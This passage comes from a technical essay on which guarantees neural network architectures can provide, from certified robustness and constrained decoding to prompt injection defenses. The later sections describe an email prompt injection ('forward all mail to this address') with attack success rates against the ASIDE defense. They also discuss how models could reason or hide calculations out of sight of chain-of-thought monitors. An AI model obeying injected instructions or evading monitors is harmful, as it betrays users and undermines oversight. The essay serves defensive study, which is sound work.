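Tests agreed with the theory. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, no two gave the same vector in any model tested. A second test added every possible next token to the ten prompts with the most similar vectors. This gave over 343 billion pairs per model, and again no pair had identical vectors.

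The causal mask makes it practical to recover a prompt from the stored vectors, so storing them in effect stores the user's text. The vector at position 1 depends only on the first token, so a program can try every token there until one produces the stored vector, then do the same at position 2. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, this takes at most about a million trials, while trying whole prompts could take 10⁹⁴. With a faster search based on the same idea, Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all 100 of their test prompts exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each.

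Still, injectivity does not hold by construction, because some weights violate it, whereas a correct causal mask blocks information from later tokens whatever the weights are. If two tokens have identical starting vectors, for example, swapping one for the other changes nothing the network computes. Ordinary training has probability zero of producing identical vectors, but a person could create them by editing the weights.

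The theorem also assumes real numbers, but computers can represent only finitely many of them. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in several models after rounding their weights to 4 or 8 bits, but collisions must exist in some models. The last vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which take up 131,072 bits even in 32-bit format. Specifying a prompt of 10,000 tokens from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes roughly 170,000 bits. On average, then, more than 2³⁸⁰⁰⁰ such prompts must share each possible vector. Testing billions of pairs still has practically no chance of finding a collision.

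## Judging what a guarantee says about behavior

An engineer can make a road-sign classifier invariant to shifts, bound its sensitivity to small changes and, if it processes video, block information from later frames. The classifier can still label every stop sign as a speed limit sign. "Recognizes stop signs" is a semantic property, one that refers to what inputs and outputs mean to people. The constructions described so far guarantee such properties only where people have already given each input a meaning, as in a lender's table. This limitation is partly mathematical and permanent, and partly depends on what people have so far managed to write down.

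### What all networks of an architecture have in common

An architecture guarantees a property only if every network it permits has that property. The more functions an architecture can represent, the fewer properties they all share. Designers usually want an architecture to represent as many functions as possible, which makes further guarantees harder to provide.

A universal approximation result can show that a design does not guarantee a property. Suppose the design's networks can approximate every function with property P as closely as desired. Suppose also that some function g has P but violates another property Q, and that every function close enough to g also violates Q. Some network of the design is that close to g, so it violates Q, and the design does not guarantee Q.

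The argument applies only when a function clearly lacks a property, meaning that every function close enough to it lacks the property too. For example, every ReLU network with one input has a graph made of straight pieces. The curve x² doesn't, but ReLU networks can approximate it arbitrarily well on a bounded region, so the argument doesn't rule out this guarantee. The failures people worry about are usually clear ones. If a network gives a stop sign a score of 5 for "speed limit" and 1 for "stop", every network whose scores are within 1 of these makes the same mistake.

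For symmetry, the relevant theorem relies on the fact that a small part of an equivariant function's output determines the rest. With the circular four-value signals used earlier, the second output value for any input equals the first output value for that input shifted one place to the left. Kumagai and Sannai (2020), in *Universal Approximation Theorem for Equivariant Maps by Group CNNs*, use this fact to convert ordinary networks into group-convolutional ones. If an ordinary network approximates the small part to within ε, some group-convolutional network with the same number of layers approximates the whole output to within 2ε.

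The theorem requires a compact set of inputs (for ordinary images, a bounded set that includes its boundary) and an activation function with a finite Lipschitz constant. It also requires the group to move input and output positions in compatible ways, which excludes a single invariant score. For a finite group, a designer can still approximate such a score by approximating the function that writes it at every position and then averaging over positions. The filters may be as large as the image, unlike the small ones in most real networks. *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning* (Maruyama, 2025) proves a similar theorem for many structures besides groups, including orderings and graphs, using some layers that ordinary equivariant networks lack.

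What a Lipschitz network can compute depends on its design. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that a network with ReLU activations and weight matrices of norm at most 1 cannot compute even the absolute value |x|. The usual formula, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), needs two matrices of norm √2, and scaling both down to norm 1 gives only |x|/2. A network that sorts its activations can compute |x| exactly with matrices of norm 1. The first layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2, the activation puts the larger one first, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2.

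The ReLU design therefore also has the unwanted guarantee that it never computes |x| or anything very close to it. A design that is not universal tends to exclude functions because of their shape, whether or not their behavior is good.

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, prove that ReLU networks with suitable skip connections can approximate every function with d inputs, one output and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on a compact set. The proof writes a piecewise-linear function as the largest of several minima of linear functions. A layer can compare two values at a time because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). Each layer needs only d + 3 numbers: the d inputs, the two values being compared and the largest minimum so far. More complicated functions need more layers but no more width.

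The question is still open for functions with several logits. Murari and colleagues prove that a related design can approximate these functions, but its networks can exceed the Lipschitz limit. *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (2020) shows that one-layer networks within a given Lipschitz limit can approximate every function within that limit on bounded sets. However, this result describes an idealized set of networks and gives no method for keeping a network in that set during training.

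The four-layer theorem of Mikulincer and Reichman, described earlier, serves the same purpose for networks that are monotonic in every input. Sartor and colleagues extend it from threshold units to other non-decreasing activations, provided that the activations in successive layers flatten out on opposite sides.

The main weakness of this argument is the size of the networks involved. For a function with ten inputs, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and an allowed error of 0.1, Mikulincer and Reichman's construction uses about 10¹⁶ units. A theorem about networks of unlimited size does not prove that a particular network of ordinary size can behave badly. A second result in the same paper partly answers this objection. With d inputs, a four-layer network with (d + 2)n units can fit any n examples exactly, as long as no example is assigned a lower output than another that it equals or exceeds in every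 input. For ten inputs and 1,000 loan applicants, 12,000 units are enough to give the applicants any scores that meet this condition, including absurd ones.

### The relabeling argument

A simpler argument works for the exact architecture someone plans to use, whatever its size. The last layer of a classifier usually computes each logit as w·h + b, where h is the list of features from the layers below, and each class has its own row of weights w and constant b. Swapping the rows and constants for "stop sign" and "speed limit" gives another set of weights that the same architecture permits. The new network outputs "speed limit" whenever the original output "stop sign", and vice versa.

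The new network keeps every guarantee:

- If shifting the image leaves h unchanged, it leaves all the logits unchanged, in whatever order they come.
- Swapping two logits does not change the length of any difference between lists of logits, so the Lipschitz constant stays the same. If the original gave "stop sign" 3.0 and "speed limit" 1.6, the new network gives 1.6 and 3.0. With L = 1, the certified radius is 0.99 in both cases.
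- A causal mask restricts which inputs can affect h, and the swap does not touch h. In a language model with separate output weights, swapping the rows for "yes" and "no" exchanges their probabilities after every text without letting in any later token.

Anything the architecture guarantees must therefore be true of both networks, and "recognizes stop signs" is true of at most one. Which of the two ordinary training favors depends on the data, because training initializes every row's weights in the same way and updates all the rows by the same rule. Swapping the two labels throughout the training data would make training exactly as likely to produce the second network as it had been to produce the first.

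A monotonic network with a single score has no rows to swap, but changing its final constant has a similar effect. Suppose a lender rejects applicants with risk scores above 0.50, and the scores range from 0.1 to 0.9. Lowering the final constant by 0.5 shifts the scores to between −0.4 and 0.4, so the lender approves everyone. The differences between scores stay the same, so the network is still monotonic.

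The argument holds only if the architecture permits the change. A designer could fix the last layer so that each logit copies one unit below it, but swapping the two corresponding units would then have the same effect. To block every way of making the change, the designer would have to treat the stop-sign output differently from the others, in a way that depends on what stop signs look like. That knowledge would have to come from the designer rather than from training.

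Brau and colleagues point out that a network that is confidently wrong about an image remains wrong throughout the certified radius. But these guarantees are still useful. If someone has checked that the network is right about an image, the certificate means it is also right about every image within the radius, as long as the right answer is the same for all of them.

### Rules that nobody can write down

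A designer can build a rule into a network only after writing it as mathematics. For a pedestrian detector, the rule might be "for every image x, if x shows a pedestrian, then f(x) = pedestrian". The designer would have to write "x shows a pedestrian" as a formula over pixel values that is true of exactly the images that show one, and that formula would already be a perfect pedestrian detector.

In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018) survey the kinds of rules that people can state precisely for neural networks. They consider it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a network that imitates human perception.

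Deception adds a further difficulty. Whether the sentence "The shop closes at six" is honest or deceptive depends on when the shop closes and what the speaker believes. If neither fact appears in the text, an honest case and a deceptive case can consist of the same tokens, and no formula over those tokens can tell them apart. A usable rule would have to refer to the world, to the network's internal state or to both.

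By contrast, symmetry, bounded sensitivity, monotonicity and causal masking need no such reference, because each compares the network's outputs on different inputs. Equivariance relates the output for an image to the output for its shifted copy. A causal mask gives two texts with the same first i tokens the same output at position i. Seshia and colleagues classify several of these properties as hyperproperties, meaning that checking them takes two or more runs of the network. These rules are easy to write and still hold after relabeling because the designer never has to specify the right output for any input.

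Some rules with an everyday meaning have exact formulas. The rules of chess determine the legal moves in every position, so a program can give each illegal move a probability of zero, whatever its network has learned. The obstacle with pedestrians is that nobody can state the rule's meaning exactly in terms of pixels.

For fairness, having a formula may still not be enough. Demographic parity requires the probability of a decision, such as approving a loan, to be the same for every group. The formula is simple, but whether it holds depends on who applies as well as on the network, so the same network can satisfy parity in one city and violate it in another. Another definition requires similar people to receive similar decisions, which looks like a Lipschitz bound, but somebody must first decide which people count as similar.

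Engineers can often write a precise rule for a whole system when they can't write one for the network inside it. Seshia and colleagues give the example of automatic emergency braking:

at all times: car moving ⇒ distance to every object > Δ.

This formula is about positions on the road, but the network receives pixels. Turning the formula into a rule for the network requires a model of the camera, the brakes and the traffic. In earlier work, some of these researchers derived constraints on the network's inputs from such a rule, but the constraints only showed where to search for failures.

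Seshia and colleagues also suggest describing each scene by its contents, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians, and treating the image as rendered from that description. A designer could then require similar scenes to produce similar outputs. This requirement would cover only images that the rendering process can produce. They describe the work on such scene descriptions as very preliminary.

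### When a stable answer becomes a wrong one

A certified radius is a mathematical proxy for the input changes that should not affect a classifier's answer. If the radius includes a change that should affect the answer, the guarantee forces an error. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) begins with the extreme case of a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, which is useless even though no attack can change its prediction.

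In another, more realistic example of theirs, a classifier of handwritten digits first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, with 0.5 as the threshold. This hardly affects its accuracy on the MNIST digits, because most of their pixels are already close to 0 or 1. By construction, no change that leaves every pixel on the same side of 0.5 can affect the answer. But someone can add gray strokes just below 0.5 to an image of a 1, so that people see a 4. The two images are identical after rounding, so the classifier must be wrong about at least one of them.

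Symmetry can force the same kind of error. A network that is exactly invariant to half turns cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9 if the 9 is the 6 upside down.

Jacobsen and colleagues also used an artificial task in which a formula gives the right answer, so no one has to judge the images. Each input is a point described by 500 numbers, and the classifier must tell whether its distance from the origin is 1 or 1.3. They built a classifier that ignored ten of the numbers and was still almost perfect on random test points. They then took a point at distance 1 and enlarged only the ignored numbers until the distance was 1.3. This changed the right answer without changing any number the classifier used, so its answer could not change.

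*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiments on MNIST. For each test image, a program looked for a training image of a different digit that came close to it after a small rotation, shift or similar adjustment. The program then altered the test image to resemble that digit, within a fixed limit on either the number of pixels changed or how far any pixel could change on a scale from 0 to 1. It made 100 images for each setting, and one of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in an image editor.

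Forty people then each labeled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a digit other than the original.

| Limit on the change | Made by | Successful alterations |
|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 0% |
| Few pixels (about 26 of 784 in the successful cases) | Program | 55% |
| 0.3 per pixel | Program | 21% |
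| 0.3 per pixel | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Hand | 88% |

They gave the images with the 0.4 limit to another research group's network, which had a proof of robustness. For 87% of the MNIST test images, the proof guaranteed the correct label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 images made by the program, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, much as the proof would suggest. It agreed with the people only 63% of the time, or 60% according to the paper's introduction. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with the people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

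The proof was correct, but certified robust accuracy compares the prediction for an altered image with the label of the original, so it counts the original label as correct even when the alteration has changed the digit. The proof concerned one trained network. A network whose architecture guaranteed the same radius would have the same problem, because an alteration within that radius could still change the digit without changing the network's answer.

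Tramèr and colleagues also report that training for robustness makes this problem worse. An ordinary network agreed with the people on 80% of the successful few-pixel images, 33% of those with the 0.3 limit and 51% of those with the 0.4 limit, and every robust network in the comparison did worse on all three. These percentages come from small numbers of images, though, and in the 2019 paper the ordinary network scored only 54% on few-pixel images, below one robust network's 58%, and 0% at the 0.3 limit. A second test gives better evidence because it varied only the training. Networks trained to withstand larger changes agreed with people less often on the altered images.

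A network can be too stable and still do well on the standard test, because the MNIST digits are centered, clean, and rarely ambiguous. Adding small rotations and shifts during training increased agreement with people, but networks trained to withstand large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

### Why no single radius is right

Jacobsen and colleagues compare two changes to a photograph of a tennis ball. One replaces the ball with a strawberry and has a Euclidean length of 23.2. The other is almost invisible and has a length of 24.3. If a network guarantees the same label within a radius large enough to cover the almost invisible change, it must also give the strawberry the same label as the tennis ball. A radius below 23.2 avoids this error but doesn't cover the almost invisible change.

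The largest ImageNet radius in the earlier comparison of Lipschitz networks was 1, so certificates for photographs are much more likely to omit harmless changes than to include harmful ones. Researchers can certify relatively large changes to simple images such as digits, and those certificates do risk including harmful changes.

A better measure of distance between images would help, but a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgment if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. With this distance and one labeled example of each digit, a program could classify every image correctly by finding the nearest example. Like imperfect classifiers, imperfect distances can still be useful.

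Anyone choosing a radius should therefore test it on people as well as on the network, by searching within it for images that people would label differently, as Tramèr and colleagues did. If a program finds none, that is weak evidence of safety, because in their study the researcher working by hand succeeded more than twice as often as the program at the 0.4 limit. Jacobsen and colleagues also found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so a radius that suits one class may be too large for another.

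### What impossibility theorems rule out

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no procedure for formally certifying AI systems as aligned over an unlimited range of inputs can be sound, complete and tractable. Such a procedure examines a system and either approves or rejects it. It is sound if it never approves a system that lacks the required property, complete if it never rejects one that has it, and tractable if its running time grows at most as a power of the system's size.

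Part of the argument rests on Rice's theorem, from 1953, which concerns properties of the function that a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, suppose a procedure could always decide whether a program outputs 1 for every input. Given any program A, one could write a program B that ignores its own input, runs A and then outputs 1. B outputs 1 for every input exactly when A eventually stops, so the procedure could decide whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

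Computer scientists call such properties semantic, meaning only that they depend on the function a program computes and not on the program's code. "Never outputs a negative number" is semantic in this sense, although it involves no human meaning.

Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs that someone else supplies, so it does not prevent anyone from writing programs that have a particular property. If every program in a class ends by replacing negative results with zero, we know without analyzing the rest of the code that none of them ever outputs a negative number. As with universal approximation, the design guarantees only the property built into it, and other questions about programs in the class can remain undecidable, such as whether a program ever outputs a number above 10.

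The same distinction applies to running time. Agarwal cites the proof that exactly verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, but that proof, like the hardness results described earlier, concerns arbitrary networks. A Lipschitz network provides a certificate after a single run. In Agarwal's terms, a guarantee by construction gives up completeness, so it doesn't cover every network that has the property. A check that all weights are non-negative is sound and fast, but it rejects ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which never decreases. That hardly matters to an engineer, who needs only one good network that passes.

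Agarwal's other theorem states that a sound and tractable procedure cannot be complete, because it can test only finitely many inputs. The main example is a classifier that takes an input x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only for inputs between those two values, so a procedure that tests no input there cannot distinguish them.

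This limits testing from outside, for example by a customer who can send inputs to a model but can't see its weights. Someone who has the weights can settle the example by comparing θ with 0.05. More generally, a proof can use the weights to cover infinitely many inputs without testing each one, as every proof of monotonicity or causality in earlier sections does.

Agarwal's own experiment includes such a proof. A network with 32 hidden units was trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region of inputs. Interval arithmetic proved that it does so in a smaller square covering 49% of the region, but was inconclusive at 64% and above because the intervals were too loose, not because there were too few test points. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of points, so the property may be false in part of the region. If it is, no sound method could prove it there.

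Agarwal notes that language models in use have a fixed maximum text length and limited numerical precision, so the undecidability result does not strictly apply to them. In principle, someone could check every possible input. But with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of 10,000 tokens, which is too many to check one at a time. Any practical proof would have to use the network's structure.

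Both theorems also assume that a mathematical definition of alignment already exists. They concern how hard it is to check a rule, but people do not yet have a rule for pedestrians or deception, and a faster verifier would not provide one.

Some limits are therefore permanent. No procedure can decide, for every program, the kind of property that Rice's theorem covers, no finite set of tests can exclude a failure between the tested points without further assumptions, and no architecture that permits relabeling can guarantee the right labels. But no theorem cited here rules out an architecture that guarantees "stops for pedestrians". Nobody has built one because no exact formula is known for images that show a pedestrian in the car's path. With such a formula, it would be easy to add a final step that replaces the network's output with "brake" whenever the formula is true, and the guarantee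 would hold for any weights.

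## Attempts to guarantee rules about meaning

Many rules about outputs have exact formulas, such as which strings are valid programs, and engineers can enforce these rules whatever the network has learned. Nobody has a formula for which images show a pedestrian. For rules like this, researchers have tried substitutes for the formula, such as a second trained network or a mathematical model of the world.

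### Forbidding text by masking logits

A softmax over finite logits never gives a token zero probability, so a language model can in principle write any text, however it was trained. The program that runs the model can forbid a token by setting its logit to −∞ before the softmax, as a causal mask does with attention scores. The token's probability is then exactly zero, and the other probabilities still sum to one.

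Whether a token is acceptable usually depends on the text before it. Grammar-constrained decoding therefore uses a grammar, a set of exact rules for valid strings, to recompute the forbidden tokens at every step. For example, suppose that 1 is a valid expression and that (A+B) is valid whenever A and B are. The vocabulary has five tokens: two parentheses, 1, + and an end-of-text marker.

| Text so far | Tokens that can follow |
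|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1 or ( |
| ( | 1 or ( |
| (1 | + |
| (1+ | 1 or ( |
| (1+1 | ) |
| (1+1) | end marker |

Suppose the model has written "(1+" and its logits are 3 for the closing parenthesis, 2 for 1, 0 for the opening parenthesis and −1 for each of the other two tokens. Without a constraint, the closing parenthesis has a probability of 0.69, so the model would probably write the invalid "(1+)". A program called a completion engine finds that only 1 and the opening parenthesis can come next in a valid expression. The decoder, the program that picks the tokens, sets the other three logits to −∞, and the softmax then gives 1 a probability of 0.88 and the opening parenthesis 0.12. The decoder samples one of them according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until it picks the end marker.

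The completion engine has to determine whether any continuation would make the text valid. An ordinary grammar checker can't do this, because it would reject "(1+" as incomplete. If the engine works correctly, the text can always still become valid, and the end marker is available only once it is. Every finished text is therefore valid for any weights, though with random weights it would be meaningless. The model isn't guaranteed to finish, since it could keep opening parentheses until it reached its length limit.

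The mask can also push a model toward poor answers. Suppose a model starts 90% of its answers with A and 10% with B, and 1% of the answers starting with A are valid, while all of those starting with B are. Only about 8% of its valid answers then start with A. Constrained decoding still starts with A 90% of the time, because A can lead to a valid answer, and then forces the model into a continuation it would rarely have written.

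A grammar also constrains strings, not their meaning. A decoder can stop a model from writing a particular word, but the model can still use a synonym or another language.

### How much type rules help programs work

Grammar covers only a small part of what makes a program valid. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) studied programs that language models wrote in TypeScript, whose compiler also checks types, such as whether a value is a number or text. On average, 6% of the compile errors were grammar errors, and the other 94% were failed type checks.

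In one example, the variable num holds a number, and the model has written "parseInt(num". The function parseInt requires text, so closing the parenthesis here would produce code that is grammatical but does not compile. The completion engine of Mündler and colleagues searches for operations that turn a number into text, finds ".toString()", and allows that continuation. It rejects continuations that would leave a number in place.

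Running this engine on every token in the vocabulary took too long, so their decoder picks one token, checks it and picks again only if the check fails. With the smallest model, the first choice passed 99.4% of the time. The typical time per task still rose by 39% on one set of programming tasks and 52% on the other.

They tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion weights. When the models wrote programs from descriptions or translated them from Python, compile errors fell by 75% on one set of tasks and 52% on the other. The number of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% for writing and 5.0% for translating.

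The results for two of the models help explain the difference. Each made 636 attempts at writing programs for the first set:

| Model | Compile errors | Programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 103 → 44 | 29.1% → 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 17 → 2 | 79.6% → 81.8% |

The constraint removed 59 of the small model's compile errors but gave it only about seven more working programs. It removed 15 of the larger model's compile errors and gave it about 14 more working programs. Type rules help most when a model's solution is right apart from a small mistake, and a strong model makes few such mistakes.

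Some errors remained because the engine covers only part of TypeScript and because the researchers stopped each attempt after five minutes, even if the program was unfinished. They applied the constraint only to programs that had failed to compile without it, so the results don't show whether it would have made the others worse.

In another example, a model wrote a function to find a number's largest divisor, but the loop could end without returning anything. The decoder forced the model to add another statement, and it sensibly wrote "return 1". The model chose that value itself. The type rules required only a number, so "return 999" would also have compiled.

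### Projecting outputs onto a safe set

When a network outputs numbers, a final layer can replace each output with the nearest one in an allowed set. Suppose the output y must satisfy a·y ≤ b, where a and b are fixed. The nearest allowed output is

z = y − a · max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖².

For example, a network sets the power of two motors, and the total must not exceed 10 kilowatts, so a = (1, 1) and b = 10. If the network outputs (7, 5), the excess is 2 and ‖a‖² is also 2, so the layer subtracts 1 from each and gives (6, 4). An output that already obeys the limit stays the same. The layer's output obeys the limit for any y and therefore for any weights.

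Training can run through this layer, but the loss doesn't depend on how far the original output was over the limit. Both (7, 5) and (8, 6) become (6, 4), so they produce the same loss. With several limits, the layer usually has to run a small optimization for each input, and stopping it early can leave the output slightly outside the limits. If the allowed set is convex and the designer knows a point inside it, the layer can instead move the output straight toward that point until it enters the set. This is quicker but usually changes the output more.

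Such a set can capture real safety when the network controls a machine and the rule concerns quantities that instruments measure. Suppose a cart must stay at least 5 meters from a wall, and a network chooses its speed u toward the wall every second. If d is the distance to the wall, the margin is h = d − 5. The final layer limits u to h/2 meters per second, so the cart uses at most half of its remaining margin each second. At 25 meters the limit is 10, so the layer reduces an output of 14 to 10. A second later the cart is at 15 meters and the limit is 5. The margin can shrink but never reaches zero, whatever the network outputs. Engineers call a function like h a control barrier function.

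This example assumes that the cart can change speed instantly. A car traveling at 20 meters per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 meters per second every second, needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 meters to stop. Its margin must also subtract that distance, or the car can reach a state from which no command is safe. On a wet road that halves the braking, it needs 50 meters. The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the measured distance and the assumed braking strength.

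These conditions are realistic for the joints of a robot arm or the level of liquid in a tank. But a self-driving car often estimates distances using a network that detects objects in camera images. If that network misses a pedestrian, the final layer enforces the limit for an empty road.

### Specifications that call a second network

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use a trained network inside the rule itself. In their main example, a network f controls a car, which must slow down for stop signs. A second network g has the single task of recognizing stop signs, and the rule becomes

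if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

Both networks are just arithmetic, so a solver can search for an image x that breaks this rule. If it proves none exists, the rule holds for every possible image, as long as the weights stay the same. A designer could also build the rule in by fixing g and adding a final step that outputs "decelerate" whenever g outputs "yes". The rule then holds for any weights in f, without a solver.

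With either method, f can fail at a stop sign only if g misses the sign, so f's failure rate at stop signs is at most g's miss rate. If g misses 200 of 10,000 signs, the rule guarantees at most 200 failures. If f happens to slow down for 150 of those 200, it fails only 50 times, but the rule doesn't guarantee this.

People can only estimate g's miss rate by testing it. If g recognizes all of 3,000 randomly chosen stop signs, its miss rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. That figure applies to signs like those in the sample, not to signs altered to fool g. False alarms also affect f, which must slow down whenever g mistakes something else for a stop sign.

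Xie and colleagues recommend training f and g on different data, preferably with different architectures. Otherwise both networks may miss the same signs, and the proof would not reveal it.

The experiments used very small networks, with traffic signs reduced to 16 × 16 pixels. The researchers tested a simpler rule: if g recognizes a particular kind of sign or digit, a classifier f must give the same answer. They had not trained the networks to obey this rule. All the traffic-sign classifiers satisfied it. The solver found a violation for every digit classifier except one, for which it ran out of time. Any classifier would satisfy the rule if g never output "yes", so a proof shows little without evidence that g recognizes real examples.

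Many violations that solvers find are random noise that no camera would produce. For a rule about confident predictions, Xie and colleagues therefore added a network trained to reproduce ordinary digit images and applied the rule only to inputs that it reproduced well. The violations then looked much more like digits. But the guarantee no longer covers inputs that the added network reproduces badly, and which inputs those are depends on what that network learned.

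### Marking instructions and data differently

An email assistant receives an instruction from its developer, such as "summarize this message", together with a message from a stranger. If the message contains "forward all mail to this address", the model may follow that instruction. This attack is called prompt injection. A standard transformer represents a word the same way whether it comes from the developer or the stranger, so the model has to infer from context which instructions to follow.

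*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) builds the distinction between instructions and data into the input. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. For data tokens, ASIDE splits this list into pairs and replaces each pair (a, b) with (−b, a), which is a quarter turn. For example, the embedding (0.3, 0.8, −0.5, 0.1) becomes (−0.8, 0.3, −0.1, −0.5).

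The software around the model decides which tokens are data by their source, for example by treating every email as data. An email's sender can't remove the rotation that marks its text as data, whatever they write and whatever the model's weights are. But the rotation doesn't make the network ignore commands in that text. If developers trained the model on examples in which the rotated text contained the commands to follow, it would learn to obey that text.

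Zverev and colleagues trained six models with 7 to 13 billion weights on about 52,000 ordinary instruction-following examples that contained no attacks. They compared ASIDE with the same models trained without rotation, which used special tokens and a written explanation to distinguish instructions from data. To measure separation, they inserted an unrelated command into either the instructions or the data. A model scores well if it carries out the command when it is in the instructions but not when it is in the data. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model, mostly without making the models less useful.

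They also tested the models on four sets of attacks hidden in data. The table gives the average share that succeeded:

| Attacks | Without rotation | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ-ID | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ-OOD | 45% | 36% |

With ASIDE, the attack success rate on StruQ-OOD fell from 24% to 11% for Mistral 7B but rose from 45% to 50% for Llama 2 7B. When the attack came from the user instead of the data, ASIDE lowered the success rate by about 9 percentage points on two benchmarks and by 3 on a third, and made no difference on the fourth.

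Another experiment shows that the rotation itself has an effect. When the researchers removed the rotation from the embeddings of the inserted command's tokens and changed nothing else, the model obeyed the command almost twice as often.

These standard attack collections were not designed to defeat ASIDE, so an attacker who adapted to it might succeed more often. Even a 5% success rate is high for an assistant that reads strangers' email, because an attacker can send many messages.

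An architecture could rule out prompt injection by preventing the message from affecting the output, but then the assistant couldn't summarize the message. Other researchers use software outside the model to control the flow of instructions and data, and developers could combine that software with ASIDE.

### Bounding the reasoning that a model doesn't write down

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People and monitoring programs read it for signs of misbehavior, which works less well if a model can do the same reasoning without writing it down. The transformer architecture limits this unwritten reasoning because information within the network moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token, so a long calculation in which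 each step needs the previous one must pass through the text.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a numerical measure of this limit. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations that does not pass through anything people can interpret, such as a written token. Each operation combines at most two numbers, and operations that do not need each other's results can happen at the same time. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because the first leaves four sums, the second two and the third one.

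A network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units and one output has depth at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The first layer takes two steps, a multiplication and a ReLU. Each unit in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by their weights, adds the results in two steps and applies ReLU, which takes four steps. The output does the same without the ReLU, so it takes three. These counts are upper bounds because there may be a shallower way to compute the same function. They depend only on the architecture, so they hold for any weights.

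For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. They also wrote a program that computes a bound in seconds, but its bounds are about 28% higher than the ones they calculated by hand.

Some architectures allow far more unwritten reasoning. If a model feeds its final internal vector back into its first layer 1,000 times instead of writing tokens, the chain of unwritten reasoning becomes about 1,000 times longer. If it can also store such vectors in a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next, the model's size no longer limits the depth of that reasoning.

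The result depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) computes a bound for Google's diffusion language model, which repeatedly revises a block of tokens. The bound is 23,571 if people can interpret what the model passes from one round to the next, and 608,016 if they can't. These are 1.1 and 28.6 times the bound for the comparable Gemma 4 model.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more specific rule that developers can apply before training. An intermediate output counts as interpretable only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating text or other material that people understand. Developers must not add outputs without such a meaning, or change the model so that it uses the outputs to encode another kind of data. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors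 of length d and a text of S tokens, the depth is then roughly

L × (4·log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. With 60 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and 131,072 tokens, this gives 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000.

The bound limits how long unwritten reasoning can be, but not what it can be about. Nobody knows how much computation it takes to decide to deceive someone. A few thousand sequential steps may be enough, especially since each step can include an enormous number of parallel operations. The models described earlier that chose a rhyme before writing the line did so within these limits.

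The bound also doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning means what it appears to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer could in theory hide a calculation undetectably in ordinary-looking text. They expect written reasoning to be understandable mainly because models learn from human text, and they warn that much more training on problem solving could weaken this. The depth under Sheffield and colleagues' rule stays the same even if such training makes the reasoning unreadable.

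For this reason, Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting the depth alongside direct tests of how well people can monitor a model. They note that such monitoring works much less well for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessors. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Greater depth may have contributed to the decline in monitoring, but the cause is unclear.

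### Guarantees based on a model of the world

The most ambitious proposal is guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a limit on how much an action raises the risk of harm compared with doing nothing.

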